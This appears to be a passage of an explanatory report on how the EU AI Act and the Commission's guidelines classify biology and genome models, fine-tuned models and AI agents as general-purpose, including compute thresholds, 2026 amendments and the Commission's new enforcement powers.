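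The preamble supports the opposite conclusion, because such a model is trained by self-supervision and has far more than a billion parameters. The guidelines also say that a model that fails the first check can, in exceptional cases, still be general-purpose if it displays significant generality. That depends on whether work such as predicting the effects of mutations and designing genes amounts to a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission's examples suggest it does not, since they treat even "chess or video games" and "weather patterns or physical systems" as narrow sets. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

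Whether a model counts as general-purpose affects its provider's legal duties. Providers of general-purpose models have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for free and open models. The strictest duties, which include assessing risks to society as a whole, apply only to general-purpose models whose abilities match those of the most advanced ones. The law presumes that a general-purpose model has such abilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. These duties would not cover a model that could design dangerous viruses if it was too narrow to be general-purpose, however much compute its developers had used, though other laws might.

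Adapting a language model to one field does not normally create a new general-purpose model with a new provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A hospital that adapted a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would need to use more than 10²⁴ FLOP on its own medical training, which is very unlikely. If the original developer does the extra training, the result counts as the same model.

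EU law treats the agent that calls AlphaFold differently from the language model inside it. According to the European Parliament's summary *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The language model would be a general-purpose model whether or not it could reach AlphaFold. The agent as a whole would face the rules for high-risk systems if its makers intended it for a use such as hiring or border control. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat several connected systems as one when their joint purpose or output materially influences a decision about a person. The Commission wants to stop companies from avoiding the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. Burnell and colleagues had other reasons for rating whole systems, but in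 both cases an assessor would examine a specialist program as part of the agent that contains it.

Parts of the law have changed since the 2025 guidelines. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* describes an amending law, applicable from 27 July 2026, that postpones the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 and bans AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. None of the changes it describes affects the definition of a general-purpose model. *EU AI Act News* also mentions guidelines on general-purpose AI dated 18 July 2026. The year is probably an error, since the Commission issued its existing guidelines on 18 July 2025 and 18 July 2026 was a Saturday.

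Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with a large biology model therefore has more reason to find out whether the model counts as general-purpose. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and says it may use benchmarks in future. A genome model could then look more general if the Commission chose many biology tests than if it chose only one.
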